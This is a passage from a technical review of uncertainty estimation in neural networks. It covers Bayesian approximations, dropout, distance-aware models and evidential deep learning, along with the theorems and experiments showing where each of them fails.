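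The experimental results were also mixed. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise scaled by 100 fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost exactly the ideal 50%. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the width of the prior partly to give low confidence on noise, so the test resembled the tuning. With more than two classes, which their theorem doesn't cover, the last-layer method failed on one data set, the ten MNIST digits. It was 99.9% confident on strongly scaled noise, whereas one Laplace approximation over all layers was 55.6% confident. They nevertheless write that all the Bayesian methods performed well in this setting.

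In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) traced the remaining confidence to the variance, which grows only with the square of the distance. They added the variance of a model with infinitely many ReLUs, which grows with the cube of the distance. Adding 0.04α³ in the example lowers the probability at a scale of 250 from 0.83 to 0.52, and in the limit it reaches 0.5. The extra term can be added to any trained network, but in its basic form it depends on distance from the origin of the input space, not from the training examples. The user therefore has to centre and shrink the data so that it lies near the origin, where the term is practically zero. As a result, a hole in the middle of the data would get almost no additional uncertainty.

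### Uncertainty in a gap between two clusters

Gaps like this are common in low-dimensional problems, for example when a sensor is switched off for a month. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the popular approximations often cannot express higher uncertainty in a gap than at the data on either side.

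Their first theorem is about mean-field networks, the usual variational Bayesian networks with independent weights. It applies to two inputs on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the output variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same bound holds on lines perpendicular to a plane where one input coordinate is zero, for points closer to the plane than both inputs. If the variance is 0.01 at two clusters of data placed this way, it cannot exceed 0.02 at these points between them, so the standard deviation can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.14.

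The second theorem is stricter. With Monte Carlo dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so at any point on the straight line between two inputs, it can never exceed the larger of the variances at those two inputs.

Both results come from the independence of the weights, as a network with three hidden units shows. Let the units compute ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), and give them the output weights w, −2w and w, where w is random with variance 1. The three weights then move together. Their contributions cancel at x = −1 and x = 1 but not at 0, so the variance is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, which is the desired bump. Now keep the variances of the three weights but make them independent. Nothing cancels any more, and the variance is 0 at −1, 1 at 0 and 8 at 1. Independent contributions can only add up, and each is a squared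 ReLU multiplied by a positive number, which is convex. (For mean-field networks the hidden weights are random too, which complicates the proof and loosens the bound.)

These theorems hold for every setting of the weights' distributions, so a better optimiser, prior or penalty cannot remove the limitation. Foong and colleagues confirmed this by training networks with 50 hidden units directly to match a target variance that peaked in the middle. Both kinds of network underestimated the variance at the centre and overestimated it outside.

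An exact posterior can also lack a bump, as in Bayesian linear regression, where the variance is convex without any approximation. To test whether the approximations were at fault, Foong and colleagues compared mean-field and dropout networks with two references on a data set of two clusters. The references were Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that Bayesian networks approach as their hidden layers become infinitely wide. The Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula for regression with normal noise. The two references agreed almost perfectly and were markedly less certain in the gap. The mean-field and dropout networks were as confident in the gap as at the data, so the fault lay with the approximations.

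#### What more layers change

This limitation does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that such networks, whether mean-field or dropout, can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. In the mean-field construction, the first layers have almost no randomness and compute the desired mean and standard deviation. The output layer multiplies the mean by a fixed weight of 1 and the standard deviation by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1, then adds the two products. The theorem does not hold for dropout if the inputs can also drop out.

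This result concerns what the networks can represent, and training may not find such a solution. Foong and colleagues divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by that of the trained network at 300 points on the line through both clusters. The ratio was often around ten in the gap, where the networks were severely overconfident, while at the clusters they were somewhat underconfident. Adding layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started from weights that already produced the right bump in uncertainty, further training removed it, which suggests that the variational objective itself is at least part of the cause.

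The consequences can be severe in active learning. Foong and colleagues tested this on a ship propulsion data set with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each method started with five random examples, then added the example with the highest estimated uncertainty, repeating this step 50 times. The table gives the final test errors. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer, uncertain examples | One hidden layer, random examples | Four hidden layers, uncertain examples | Four hidden layers, random examples |
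|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by uncertainty was far worse than choosing them at random. The mean-field network kept selecting examples from the outer clusters and selected none from those nearest the centre, as expected from the theorem. Dropout's uncertainty stayed high at clusters it had already sampled heavily, which fits the duplicate-data lemma. With four layers, both methods did roughly as well as random choice, but the Gaussian process improved on random choice by a factor of three.

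It is unclear how far this carries over to photographs or text. Foong and colleagues regard it as most relevant to problems with few input dimensions, because in a space with thousands of dimensions few points lie between others. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that assuming independent weights becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper, citing results on large image benchmarks among other evidence. But the two groups measured different things, and a network can score well on a benchmark even if its uncertainty is very unlike that of the exact posterior.

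#### A check on dropout in 2025

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the comparison with different amounts of data. They drew noisy points from a sine wave added to a random parabola, left out everything between −0.5 and 0.5, and trained on 15, 50 or 150 points. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

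Dropout and the two reference methods all predicted the curve better as the number of points grew. The reference methods' error bands were narrow at the data and widened in the gap and beyond the outermost points. Dropout's band had roughly the same width everywhere, and it widened evenly when Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2. In a second test, on a surface with a hole in the data, dropout again gave a constant variance, despite large errors inside the hole. The Gaussian process's variance did rise in the hole, although it was trained on only 500 points and dropout on 10,000.

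The network had two hidden layers, so the convexity theorem did not apply to it. It could have represented a wider band in the gap, but ordinary dropout training did not produce one. The comparison is imperfect because the sampled network used a different activation function (tanh) and the dropout rate was the same throughout. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely.

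Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts partly restored the expected shape of the uncertainty band. The individual networks' predictions differed most where data were scarce, so the combined band widened there. Training the networks without dropout, which makes the method essentially a deep ensemble, brought the shape even closer to the Bayesian references.

### Very wide networks that ignore the data

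The gap experiments used mean-field networks of moderate width, which were too confident between the clusters. Extremely wide networks fail differently. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the predictions of the best possible mean-field approximation return to those of the prior. Training then doesn't reduce uncertainty even at the training points, so the uncertainty cannot indicate where the data are.

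The theorem has several conditions:

- The data set stays fixed while the width grows.
- The noise is normal, with the same variance everywhere.
- The weights have independent standard normal priors, and each layer divides its output by the square root of the width, which keeps the prior over functions reasonable.
- The activation function is odd, meaning that flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output, and its slope is bounded. Tanh qualifies, and an extended version of the theorem covers the sigmoid.

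The result follows from a limited budget. Variational training maximises the fit to the data minus the divergence from the prior. Leaving all weights at the prior is always an option and costs no divergence, so the optimum never spends more on divergence than it could gain in fit. This maximum, K, depends on the data but not on the width. For one hidden layer of M units and a single input x, the average prediction then cannot be further from zero than

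2(1 + |x|)K / √M

With K = 5 and x = 1, this allows a deviation of 2 for a network with 100 units but only 0.02 for one with a million. A larger network must shift more weights to express the same function, but the budget doesn't grow with the number of weights.

Odd activation functions matter because their average output under the prior is zero, so shifting the output weights can't change the network's average prediction unless the hidden layer also uses part of the budget. A ReLU's average output is positive and varies with the input. Shifting each of M output weights by 1/√M therefore produces an average prediction that varies with the input, and the squared shifts add up to 1 whatever the width. Coker and colleagues used this construction to build a data set on which a ReLU network with about four million hidden units did not return to the prior. On another data set, with only two points,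 the same kind of network still looked much like the prior. In further tests, wider ReLU networks fitted the data worse, though not always because they approached the prior.

Coker and colleagues describe their bounds as too loose for networks of ordinary size. More data also counteracts the effect, since the proof for one hidden layer requires the width to grow faster than the square of the number of examples. But the bound is a worst case, and the effect appeared at much smaller widths in a small experiment with two training targets, −1 and 1, where networks of more than about 1,000 units predicted within roughly 0.01 of zero. Practitioners often give the divergence term less weight than the theory prescribes because this improves predictions, and Coker and colleagues suggest that it may offset the excessive pull towards the prior.

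### Distance-aware networks

Hein and colleagues had also pointed out that radial basis function networks are not overconfident far from the training data. Each unit's output in such a network fades with distance from a stored point, so far from all the stored points, every class score is near zero and the predicted class probabilities are about equal. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, tried to make ordinary deep networks uncertain far from the training data too. They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty depends only on the distance to the training data and rises with it.

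They support the requirement with a worst-case argument. If an adversary can choose the true label probabilities outside the region covered by the training data, and the score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the best strategy is to trust the model inside the region and give all classes equal probability outside it. This proves that uncertainty should rise away from the training data, but only under the worst-case assumption.

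An ordinary classifier fails the requirement because its confidence depends on distance from the boundary between classes. It can confidently label both a cat photograph and a meaningless image "cat" if both lie far on that side of the boundary. The hidden layers may add to the problem by discarding information that isn't needed to separate the classes. An unfamiliar input can then have the same internal representation as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse.

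SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), developed by Liu and colleagues, replaces a network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises with distance from the training examples in the hidden representation. It also limits the size of the weights in the hidden layers so that distances in that representation continue to reflect distances between inputs. This limit applies to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most c times the distance between those inputs, with c below 1, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

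The guarantee is weak for deep networks because these factors compound with each block. Different inputs never collapse into one, but with c = 0.5 and ten blocks, the theorem allows two inputs to end up a thousand times closer together or 58 times further apart.

SNGP nonetheless did well in tests by Liu and colleagues, who trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used their uncertainty to pick out photographs of house numbers. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. SNGP scored 0.990, ahead of dropout (0.971), a ten-member ensemble (0.964) and a plain network (0.781). It took about 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 38 for the ensemble. Without the limit on the weights, SNGP scored 0.976, so both changes contributed.

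A later paper on the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats distance from the data and distance from the class boundary as equally important. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), an independent test by Postels, Segu and colleagues, illustrates why both matter. They objected that earlier work had mostly checked whether such methods detect images unlike the training data. They tested whether the uncertainty also indicates which predictions are wrong as conditions gradually worsen through blur, noise, rain or dusk. They measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. Guessing would score 0.5.

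| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a plain network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU, another distance-aware method, estimates uncertainty from the density of training examples around an input's hidden representation. It did worse than the plain network's entropy everywhere, and worse than guessing in the driving simulation. SNGP was the best of the single-pass methods. Postels and colleagues write that it consistently beat the plain network, but it was slightly behind on the driving data. Making the hidden layers preserve distances more strictly did not reliably improve the results. Postels and colleagues suspect that the underlying distance, a sum of squared pixel differences, means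 little for images.

Dropout can do well here despite failing in the gap experiments because the two tests measure different things. A prediction can be wrong because the image is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Dropout's averaged probabilities reflect this ambiguity, while DDU's density measure excludes it by design. DDU's low scores therefore do not prove that it measures unfamiliarity badly, but they do show that unfamiliarity alone is a poor guide to errors, which many users want uncertainty estimates to predict.

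### Whether better inference would help

A more accurate posterior does not always fix the problem, even though the methods closest to exact Bayesian inference behaved best in the gap experiments. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues found that networks with near-exact posteriors can do badly when the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

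Even exact Bayesian inference allows this failure. Suppose a pixel in the corner of every training image is black, with a brightness of zero. The weights attached to it have no effect on any training prediction, so their exact posterior equals their prior. If the test images contain a little noise, each sampled network multiplies the noise in that pixel by its own arbitrary weight. With 100 such pixels at a brightness of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the input to each hidden unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary training with weight decay avoids this problem because the penalty pulls the unused weights to zero, so the noise has no effect.

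In this example the uncertainty rises away from the training data, as it should, because the sampled networks disagree more on the noisy images. The averaged prediction may still be worse than that of a single ordinary network, which is unaffected by the noise in the corner. More accurate sampling cannot fix this, because the random weights already follow the prior exactly. A prior that favored small weights on pixels that never vary in the training data would avoid the problem. Wenzel and colleagues had also blamed the prior in 2020 for the poor performance of deep Bayesian image networks, after concluding that their sampling was accurate enough.

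## Evidential networks whose uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data (2018 to 2026)

An evidential network has a single set of weights, so it cannot measure uncertainty by the disagreement between members, as an ensemble does. It is supposed to learn during training how wide its second-order distribution should be. The approach spread quickly after 2018 because each prediction takes a single pass. Since 2022, several groups have shown that networks cannot learn this width from the usual training losses. Depending on the loss, the width that minimizes it is zero, arbitrary, or fixed by a setting the user chose before seeing any data.

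### Evidence as pseudo-counts

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, started from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of Bayesian probability that lets a person express "I do not know" by leaving part of their belief unassigned. Their network is an ordinary classifier with ReLUs in place of the final softmax, so each class receives a number that is zero or positive, which they call evidence. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The uncertainty is K/S, where K is the number of classes and S is the sum of the parameters. Later papers call this uncertainty vacuity.

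With ten classes and no evidence, all parameters are 1, S is 10 and the uncertainty is 1. If the network outputs 40 for the first class and 0 for the others, the first parameter is 41, S is 50 and the uncertainty is 0.2. The expected probability of the first class is 41/50, or 0.82.

A statistician who starts with a flat prior for a ten-sided die and then sees the first side come up 40 times gets exactly this distribution. The network's 40 is not a count of observations, so its meaning depends entirely on how the network was trained.

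Sensoy and colleagues tried three losses and kept the one that worked best in their experiments. It draws a list of class probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution, takes the squared difference from the correct label (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), and averages over the draws. For each class, this average has a simple form:

(label − expected probability)² + variance of the probability

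They added a penalty for misleading evidence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a flat Dirichlet distribution after removing the evidence for the correct class. The weight of this penalty rises from 0 to 1 during the first ten passes through the training data, because applying it at full strength from the start could make the network assign maximum uncertainty to the examples it still gets wrong.

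In their demonstration, an ordinary network classified a rotated handwritten 1 as a 2 at angles between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability in both cases. The evidential network became much less certain beyond about 50 degrees.

Other groups kept the Dirichlet output and changed how the network produces it. In 2018, Malinin and Gales trained their prior networks on unusual images as well as normal ones. The training target is a Dirichlet distribution with 100 or 1,000 extra counts on the correct class for a normal image, and a flat Dirichlet distribution for an unusual one. The user has to supply the unusual images, and it is hard to know in advance what they should look like.

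Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann designed their 2020 posterior networks to avoid this. They saw that a plain evidential network may output any amount of evidence for an input unlike its training data. A posterior network estimates how densely each class's training examples surround the input's hidden representation. It multiplies that density by the number of examples in the class to get the evidence for the class, so the evidence is close to zero when the density is.

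For numerical outcomes, *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) replaced the Dirichlet distribution with one over the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The network has four outputs: the predicted value, a pseudo-count n, and two numbers a and b that describe the noise. The aleatoric variance is b/(a − 1), and the epistemic variance is that divided by n. On nine standard data sets, the method matched or beat dropout and five-member ensembles on log-likelihood. It took about 1 millisecond per prediction, while the other two took more than 3 on most of the data sets. When trained on a cubic curve between −4 and 4, the network became less certain outside that range.

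### Two requirements for a second-order distribution

Ordinary classifiers can learn probabilities from labels because some losses, such as squared error and log loss, are lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one. Statisticians call these losses proper scoring rules. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether a similar loss exists for models that predict a distribution over probabilities, as evidential networks do.

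A second-order distribution describes what the learner knows rather than a property of the world, so the data contain nothing to compare it with. Labels are samples from the true class probabilities, so a learner can estimate those probabilities from labels. To estimate a second-order distribution in the same way, it would need samples of class probabilities, but each input has only one true list of them.

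Bengs and colleagues therefore settled for two minimal requirements, which they stated for repeated flips of one coin:

1. The uncertainty, averaged over possible flips, must never increase when the learner sees one more flip, and it must decrease at some point.
2. With unlimited flips, the second-order distribution must narrow to a single point, the coin's true chance of heads.

Exact Bayesian inference with a flat prior meets both requirements. Evidential training fails in different ways depending on the penalty and where the averaging takes place.

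### Losses that reward certainty

The first type of loss, which includes Sensoy and colleagues' loss, scores every possible chance of heads separately and then averages the scores, weighted by the second-order distribution. The average can't be lower than the lowest score, so the best second-order distribution puts all its weight on the chance of heads with that score.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 flips, and the score is the squared difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the chance of heads. The average loss is then

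0.21 + (mean − 0.7)² + variance

where the mean and variance are those of the second-order distribution. Variance only ever adds to the loss. The exact Bayesian posterior under a flat prior has a mean of 0.667 and a variance of 0.017, for a loss of 0.228. Complete certainty that the chance is 0.7 has a loss of 0.21. After a single flip that lands heads, the optimum is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

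Bengs and colleagues proved this for every convex loss, including squared error and log loss. Without a penalty, the optimum is a single point for any sample size, so uncertainty starts at zero and cannot fall, which violates the first requirement. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the result from coins to flexible networks and to numerical outcomes and counts. They also observed the effect in a network trained without a penalty on 1,000 examples, whose pseudo-counts were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

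### Losses that leave the width open

One can also average the second-order distribution first and then score the resulting prediction. This removes the reward for certainty, but the loss no longer depends on the distribution's width. Dirichlet distributions with parameters (9, 1) and (900, 100) have standard deviations of 0.090 and 0.009, but both average to (0.9, 0.1). They therefore get the same loss on every possible label, and the data cannot favour either.

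Jürgens and colleagues proved that the width is undetermined in this way both for Dirichlet distributions and for Amini and colleagues' regression method. They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different random starts, and the pseudo-counts varied widely from run to run.

In the regression method, the undetermined quantity is the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The method scores an averaged prediction that follows a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal one. The network has four outputs, but three numbers are enough to describe this curve. With a = 2, all the rows below give exactly the same curve around the same predicted value:

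| n | b | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |

The data can determine only the sum. Amini and colleagues add a penalty equal to the size of the prediction error times (2n + a), which is meant to reduce the evidence where the network is wrong. Among settings that fit equally well, this penalty is lowest for the smallest n. Taken literally, the complete loss is therefore minimized as n approaches zero and all the variance counts as epistemic, even if all of it is noise and the data are unlimited.

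Networks trained this way nevertheless give plausible results. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, attribute this to how the predicted uncertainties converge during training. A network whose training stops well short of the optimum can still have an n that varies sensibly from input to input. If so, the estimate depends on how training proceeds and not on the loss. They were also concerned that others had already applied the method in medicine and other safety-critical fields on the basis of simple one-dimensional demonstrations.

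### A penalty that fixes the width

Most evidential classifiers combine an averaged score with a penalty for departing from a flat distribution. The penalty keeps the second-order distribution from collapsing to a point, and at first glance it looks like a Bayesian prior. The resemblance is close. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker had shown in 2016 that the exact posterior is the distribution that minimises

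total log loss over all observations + divergence from the prior

The prior appears only once here. As observations accumulate, the first term grows and the second does not, so the influence of the prior fades. Bengs and colleagues point out that evidential training instead adds the penalty for every training example, so the penalty grows along with the first term and more data does not reduce its relative influence.

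Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly where this balance lies. Let λ be the weight of the penalty and v = 1/λ. For log loss and a flat prior, their argument runs as follows:

1. For a single example with label y, the loss plus the penalty is lowest for a Dirichlet distribution with v extra counts on class y and 1 everywhere. The loss measures the divergence from this target, apart from a factor and a constant.
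2. If the outcome is noisy, similar inputs come with different labels, and each label has its own target. The logarithm of the target density for class y is v times the logarithm of that class's probability, plus a constant.
3. Averaging these logarithms over the labels, in proportion to their true probabilities p(y|x), gives the logarithm of another Dirichlet density.
4. The average loss is therefore the divergence from that Dirichlet distribution, plus a constant. It is lowest when the network outputs exactly that distribution:

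Dir(1 + v·p(y|x))

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. For two classes with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and v = 10, the optimum is Dir(10, 2), which has a standard deviation of 0.10. Observing 10,000 outcomes would give an estimate of the first probability with a standard error of 0.003, about 34 times smaller. The table compares the standard errors at several sample sizes with the standard deviations at the evidential optimum.

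| Outcomes observed | Standard error of the observed frequency | Optimum, v = 10 | Optimum, v = 100 | Optimum, v = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Each setting of v is about right for one sample size and wrong for the others. The aleatoric estimate is also too high. For Dir(10, 2), the mean entropy is 0.595 bits, while the entropy of the true probabilities is 0.469 bits. The excess comes from the penalty, which also pulls the averaged prediction from 0.9 down to 0.83. The mutual information stays at 0.055 bits no matter how much data is added.

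The formula applies to a large part of the field. Shen and colleagues proved that three losses with quite different justifications are the same loss in different notation: the later version of prior networks (apart from its extra term for unusual images), a variational method called belief matching, and posterior networks. A posterior network multiplies its evidence by the number of training examples, but it also learns the density, and the loss is lowest when the product of that number and the density equals the same fixed target. Squared error also has a fixed target, though without a neat formula. Sensoy and colleagues' own penalty differs a little because it spares evidence for the correct class, but it still applies to each example, so it does not fade as data grows either.

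The theorem describes a network that reaches the optimum on unlimited data. On small data sets, a real network can be well above or below the target, so its uncertainty may still fall for a while. But the theorem does show that no fixed penalty lets the network meet the second requirement.

#### Errors in the first proofs

Bengs and colleagues had reached a weaker version of this conclusion by another route. They argued that too large a penalty violates the second requirement and too small a penalty violates the first, possibly with a gap between the two ranges. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the entropy of a single point to be zero. For a continuous quantity such as a chance of heads, it is minus infinity. With the correct value, even a tiny penalty rules out a single point, so the claim about small penalties fails. The formula above shows that the claim about large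 penalties holds for penalties of every size. The mistake does not affect the result for losses without a penalty.

The simulation in the 2022 paper is also inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that uncertainty does not decrease with sample size. For a fair coin and a penalty weight of 1, the entropy of the optimal distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 flips to 3.2 bits after 100,000, on a scale where a flat distribution has 9.97. From 100 flips onwards, each tenfold increase lowered the entropy by about 1.66 bits, as happens when a distribution's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips. This is the pattern expected when the penalty is applied once to the whole sample. Applying it once per flip, as in evidential training, would have left the entropy nearly constant.

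An obvious fix is to make λ smaller as the data set grows. With λ = 1/N, the optimum for a coin is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the number of heads plus 1 and the number of tails plus 1, which is exactly the Bayesian posterior. Bengs and colleagues mention a decreasing λ but object that the user would then control the uncertainty from outside.

A more concrete problem for a network is that the formula assigns the same v to every kind of input in the training data. Suppose 9,990 out of 10,000 skin photographs show common moles and ten show a rare disease. With λ = 1/N, the optimum credits the rare photographs with 10,000 observations too, though there are only ten. A single global constant can't reflect how much more data the network has for one group than for the other.

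### What trained networks do

Shen and colleagues trained four evidential methods on increasingly large samples and measured the average mutual information on held-out data. Accuracy rose with sample size, but mutual information hardly changed and did not approach zero. The result was the same on real data and on synthetic two-dimensional points. The aleatoric estimate, which should be a property of the data, changed with λ.

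In the synthetic tests by Grefsrud and colleagues, the evidential network's average uncertainty on the test set increased with the number of training points, while the uncertainty of the other five methods fell or stayed level. This increase is consistent with the formula, since the uncertainty of a network that is too certain after training on little data would rise toward a fixed target.

A constant estimate could still be about the right size, at least for one data set. To check this, Jürgens and colleagues proposed a reference distribution. It consists of the predictions that ordinary networks make for a given input when each is trained on a freshly drawn training set of the same size. The spread of these predictions shows how much the answer depends on the particular training set. An evidential network that represents its uncertainty faithfully should report about the same spread after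 training on a single set.

They tested this on a two-class problem with one input, where the true probability follows part of a sine wave. Training inputs came only from the left half of the range. They drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 examples) and compared the spread with the evidential networks' uncertainty estimates.

Without a penalty, the averaged score gave bands almost as narrow as lines. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially in the half without data. Other values of λ up to 0.5 did not bring the distributions much closer. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples, with a total that depends on λ.

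The comparison is somewhat too strict. The reference is centred on what a network would learn from an average training set, whereas a network trained on one set is centred on the data in that set. If a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads lands heads in only 84 of 100 flips, any sound method will be centred near 0.84. Some distance from the reference is therefore unavoidable, even for a method that gets the width right. Jürgens and colleagues don't treat the reference as the truth about epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. But none of this explains why the bands are almost lines after 100 examples. The accompanying theorem is weaker than the experiment, because it establishes only that, for any source of data, the two distributions differ for some λ and some input.

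### Detecting unusual inputs

Jürgens and colleagues offer an explanation for evidential networks' good results. Most applications only rank inputs by uncertainty, for example to flag an out-of-distribution photograph or to choose which example to have labelled next, so it doesn't matter if the scores are all ten times too large. They suspect that the scores work as estimates of how densely the training data surround an input.

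Shen and colleagues agree about the results but conclude that the networks detect unusual inputs and do not quantify uncertainty. They point to another detector, published by Liu, Wang and colleagues in 2020, which has no second-order distribution. It is an ordinary classifier trained so that the sum of its exponentiated class outputs is large for normal inputs and small for unusual ones. An evidential classifier has the same structure. The ratios of its outputs determine its class probabilities, and the sum of the outputs determines its uncertainty. Training pushes this sum towards a large constant on normal inputs.

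Two experiments support this reading. In one, they varied λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and smaller values consistently made the networks better at detecting unusual images. With λ = 0.0001, v is 10,000, so a network at the optimum would assign 10,000 observations to every normal image, out of a training set of 40,000 images. That number is a poor measure of the evidence the network has about an image, but it leaves room for a large difference between the counts for normal and unusual images.

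In the other experiment, they replaced the evidential loss with a plain squared error that pulls the logarithm of each output towards a fixed number. Detection was about as good as before, even though this loss has no Bayesian justification. The theory behind the original losses therefore contributed little to the results.

The networks were less dependable than their reputation suggested, even at detecting unusual inputs. Shen and colleagues measured how well mutual information separated normal test images from four kinds of unusual ones in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC was 0.94 for belief matching and 0.93 for Sensoy and colleagues' method, but only 0.76 for a prior network, although this was the only method that used unusual images in training. The prior network's results depended heavily on whether the architecture included batch normalisation, a common technique that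 rescales the signals inside a network.

Density estimates helped less than expected. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with a two-dimensional hidden representation so they could plot it. Uncertainty rose with distance from the training examples, as intended, but the network had mapped the unusual photographs to the same places as the normal ones. This is the feature collapse that distance-aware networks try to prevent. A successor to posterior networks scored 0.18 on photographs of house numbers, much worse than guessing, with mutual information as the uncertainty measure. It scored 0.67 with the entropy of the second-order distribution.

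Defending these uncertainty scores as useful for ranking also has limits in active learning. A ranking is enough to choose which example to label next, but deciding when to stop labelling requires a score that falls as labels come in. If the score stayed constant, a program that compared it with a fixed threshold would either never request labels or never stop requesting them.

### Learning the width from other networks

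Shen and colleagues trace the problem to training a single network. A prediction has epistemic uncertainty because other models would also have been compatible with the data. If training produces one model and ignores the others, there is no spread among models for the width of the predicted distribution to measure, and a penalty has to supply an artificial target for it.

Their repair brings the other models back, but only during training:

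1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. Train one evidential network so that its Dirichlet distribution fits the 100 predictions for each training example.

They call this bootstrap distillation. The finished network still needs only one pass per prediction, and the width of the distribution it outputs now reflects how much the 100 classifiers disagree. In the test with growing training sets, its mutual information fell steadily towards zero, unlike that of the other evidential methods.

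The method avoids a second impossibility result. In 2023 Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that practically no proper scoring rule exists for second-order distributions, even if a true second-order distribution existed. Shen and colleagues reply that this applies to losses computed from labels. In distillation, the loss compares the network's distribution directly with a collection of predicted probabilities, which losses computed from labels don't have.

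The width is still too small. Subsets that each contain 80% of the data overlap heavily, so classifiers trained on them disagree less than classifiers trained on entirely new data would. For the observed frequency of heads, the spread across such subsets is exactly half the standard error. With 10,000 flips and a 0.9 chance of heads, it would be 0.0015 instead of 0.003. For a coin, the spread shrinks at the correct rate, and doubling it would correct it. For networks, Shen and colleagues leave to future work a proof that the uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data.

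Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales had already distilled ordinary deep ensembles in 2020, and Fathullah and Gales had distilled dropout in 2022. Because the student copies the teacher's spread, it also copies the teacher's faults. For example, a network that imitates dropout at a fixed rate inherits a spread that does not shrink when the training data are duplicated.

The distilled methods' advantage in detecting unusual images depended on the data set. On CIFAR-10, bootstrap distillation had an average AUROC of 0.95, barely above belief matching at 0.94. The distilled methods were more clearly ahead on CIFAR-100, where a distilled ensemble scored 0.76 and belief matching 0.71. Bootstrap distillation's uncertainty vanishes with more data and belief matching's does not, so their near-tie on CIFAR-10 is further evidence that detection scores don't distinguish the two kinds of method. Distillation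 also required training 100 classifiers, which gives up much of the computational saving that made evidential networks attractive. Using fewer classifiers made detection worse, particularly on CIFAR-100.

### Better penalties and richer distributions

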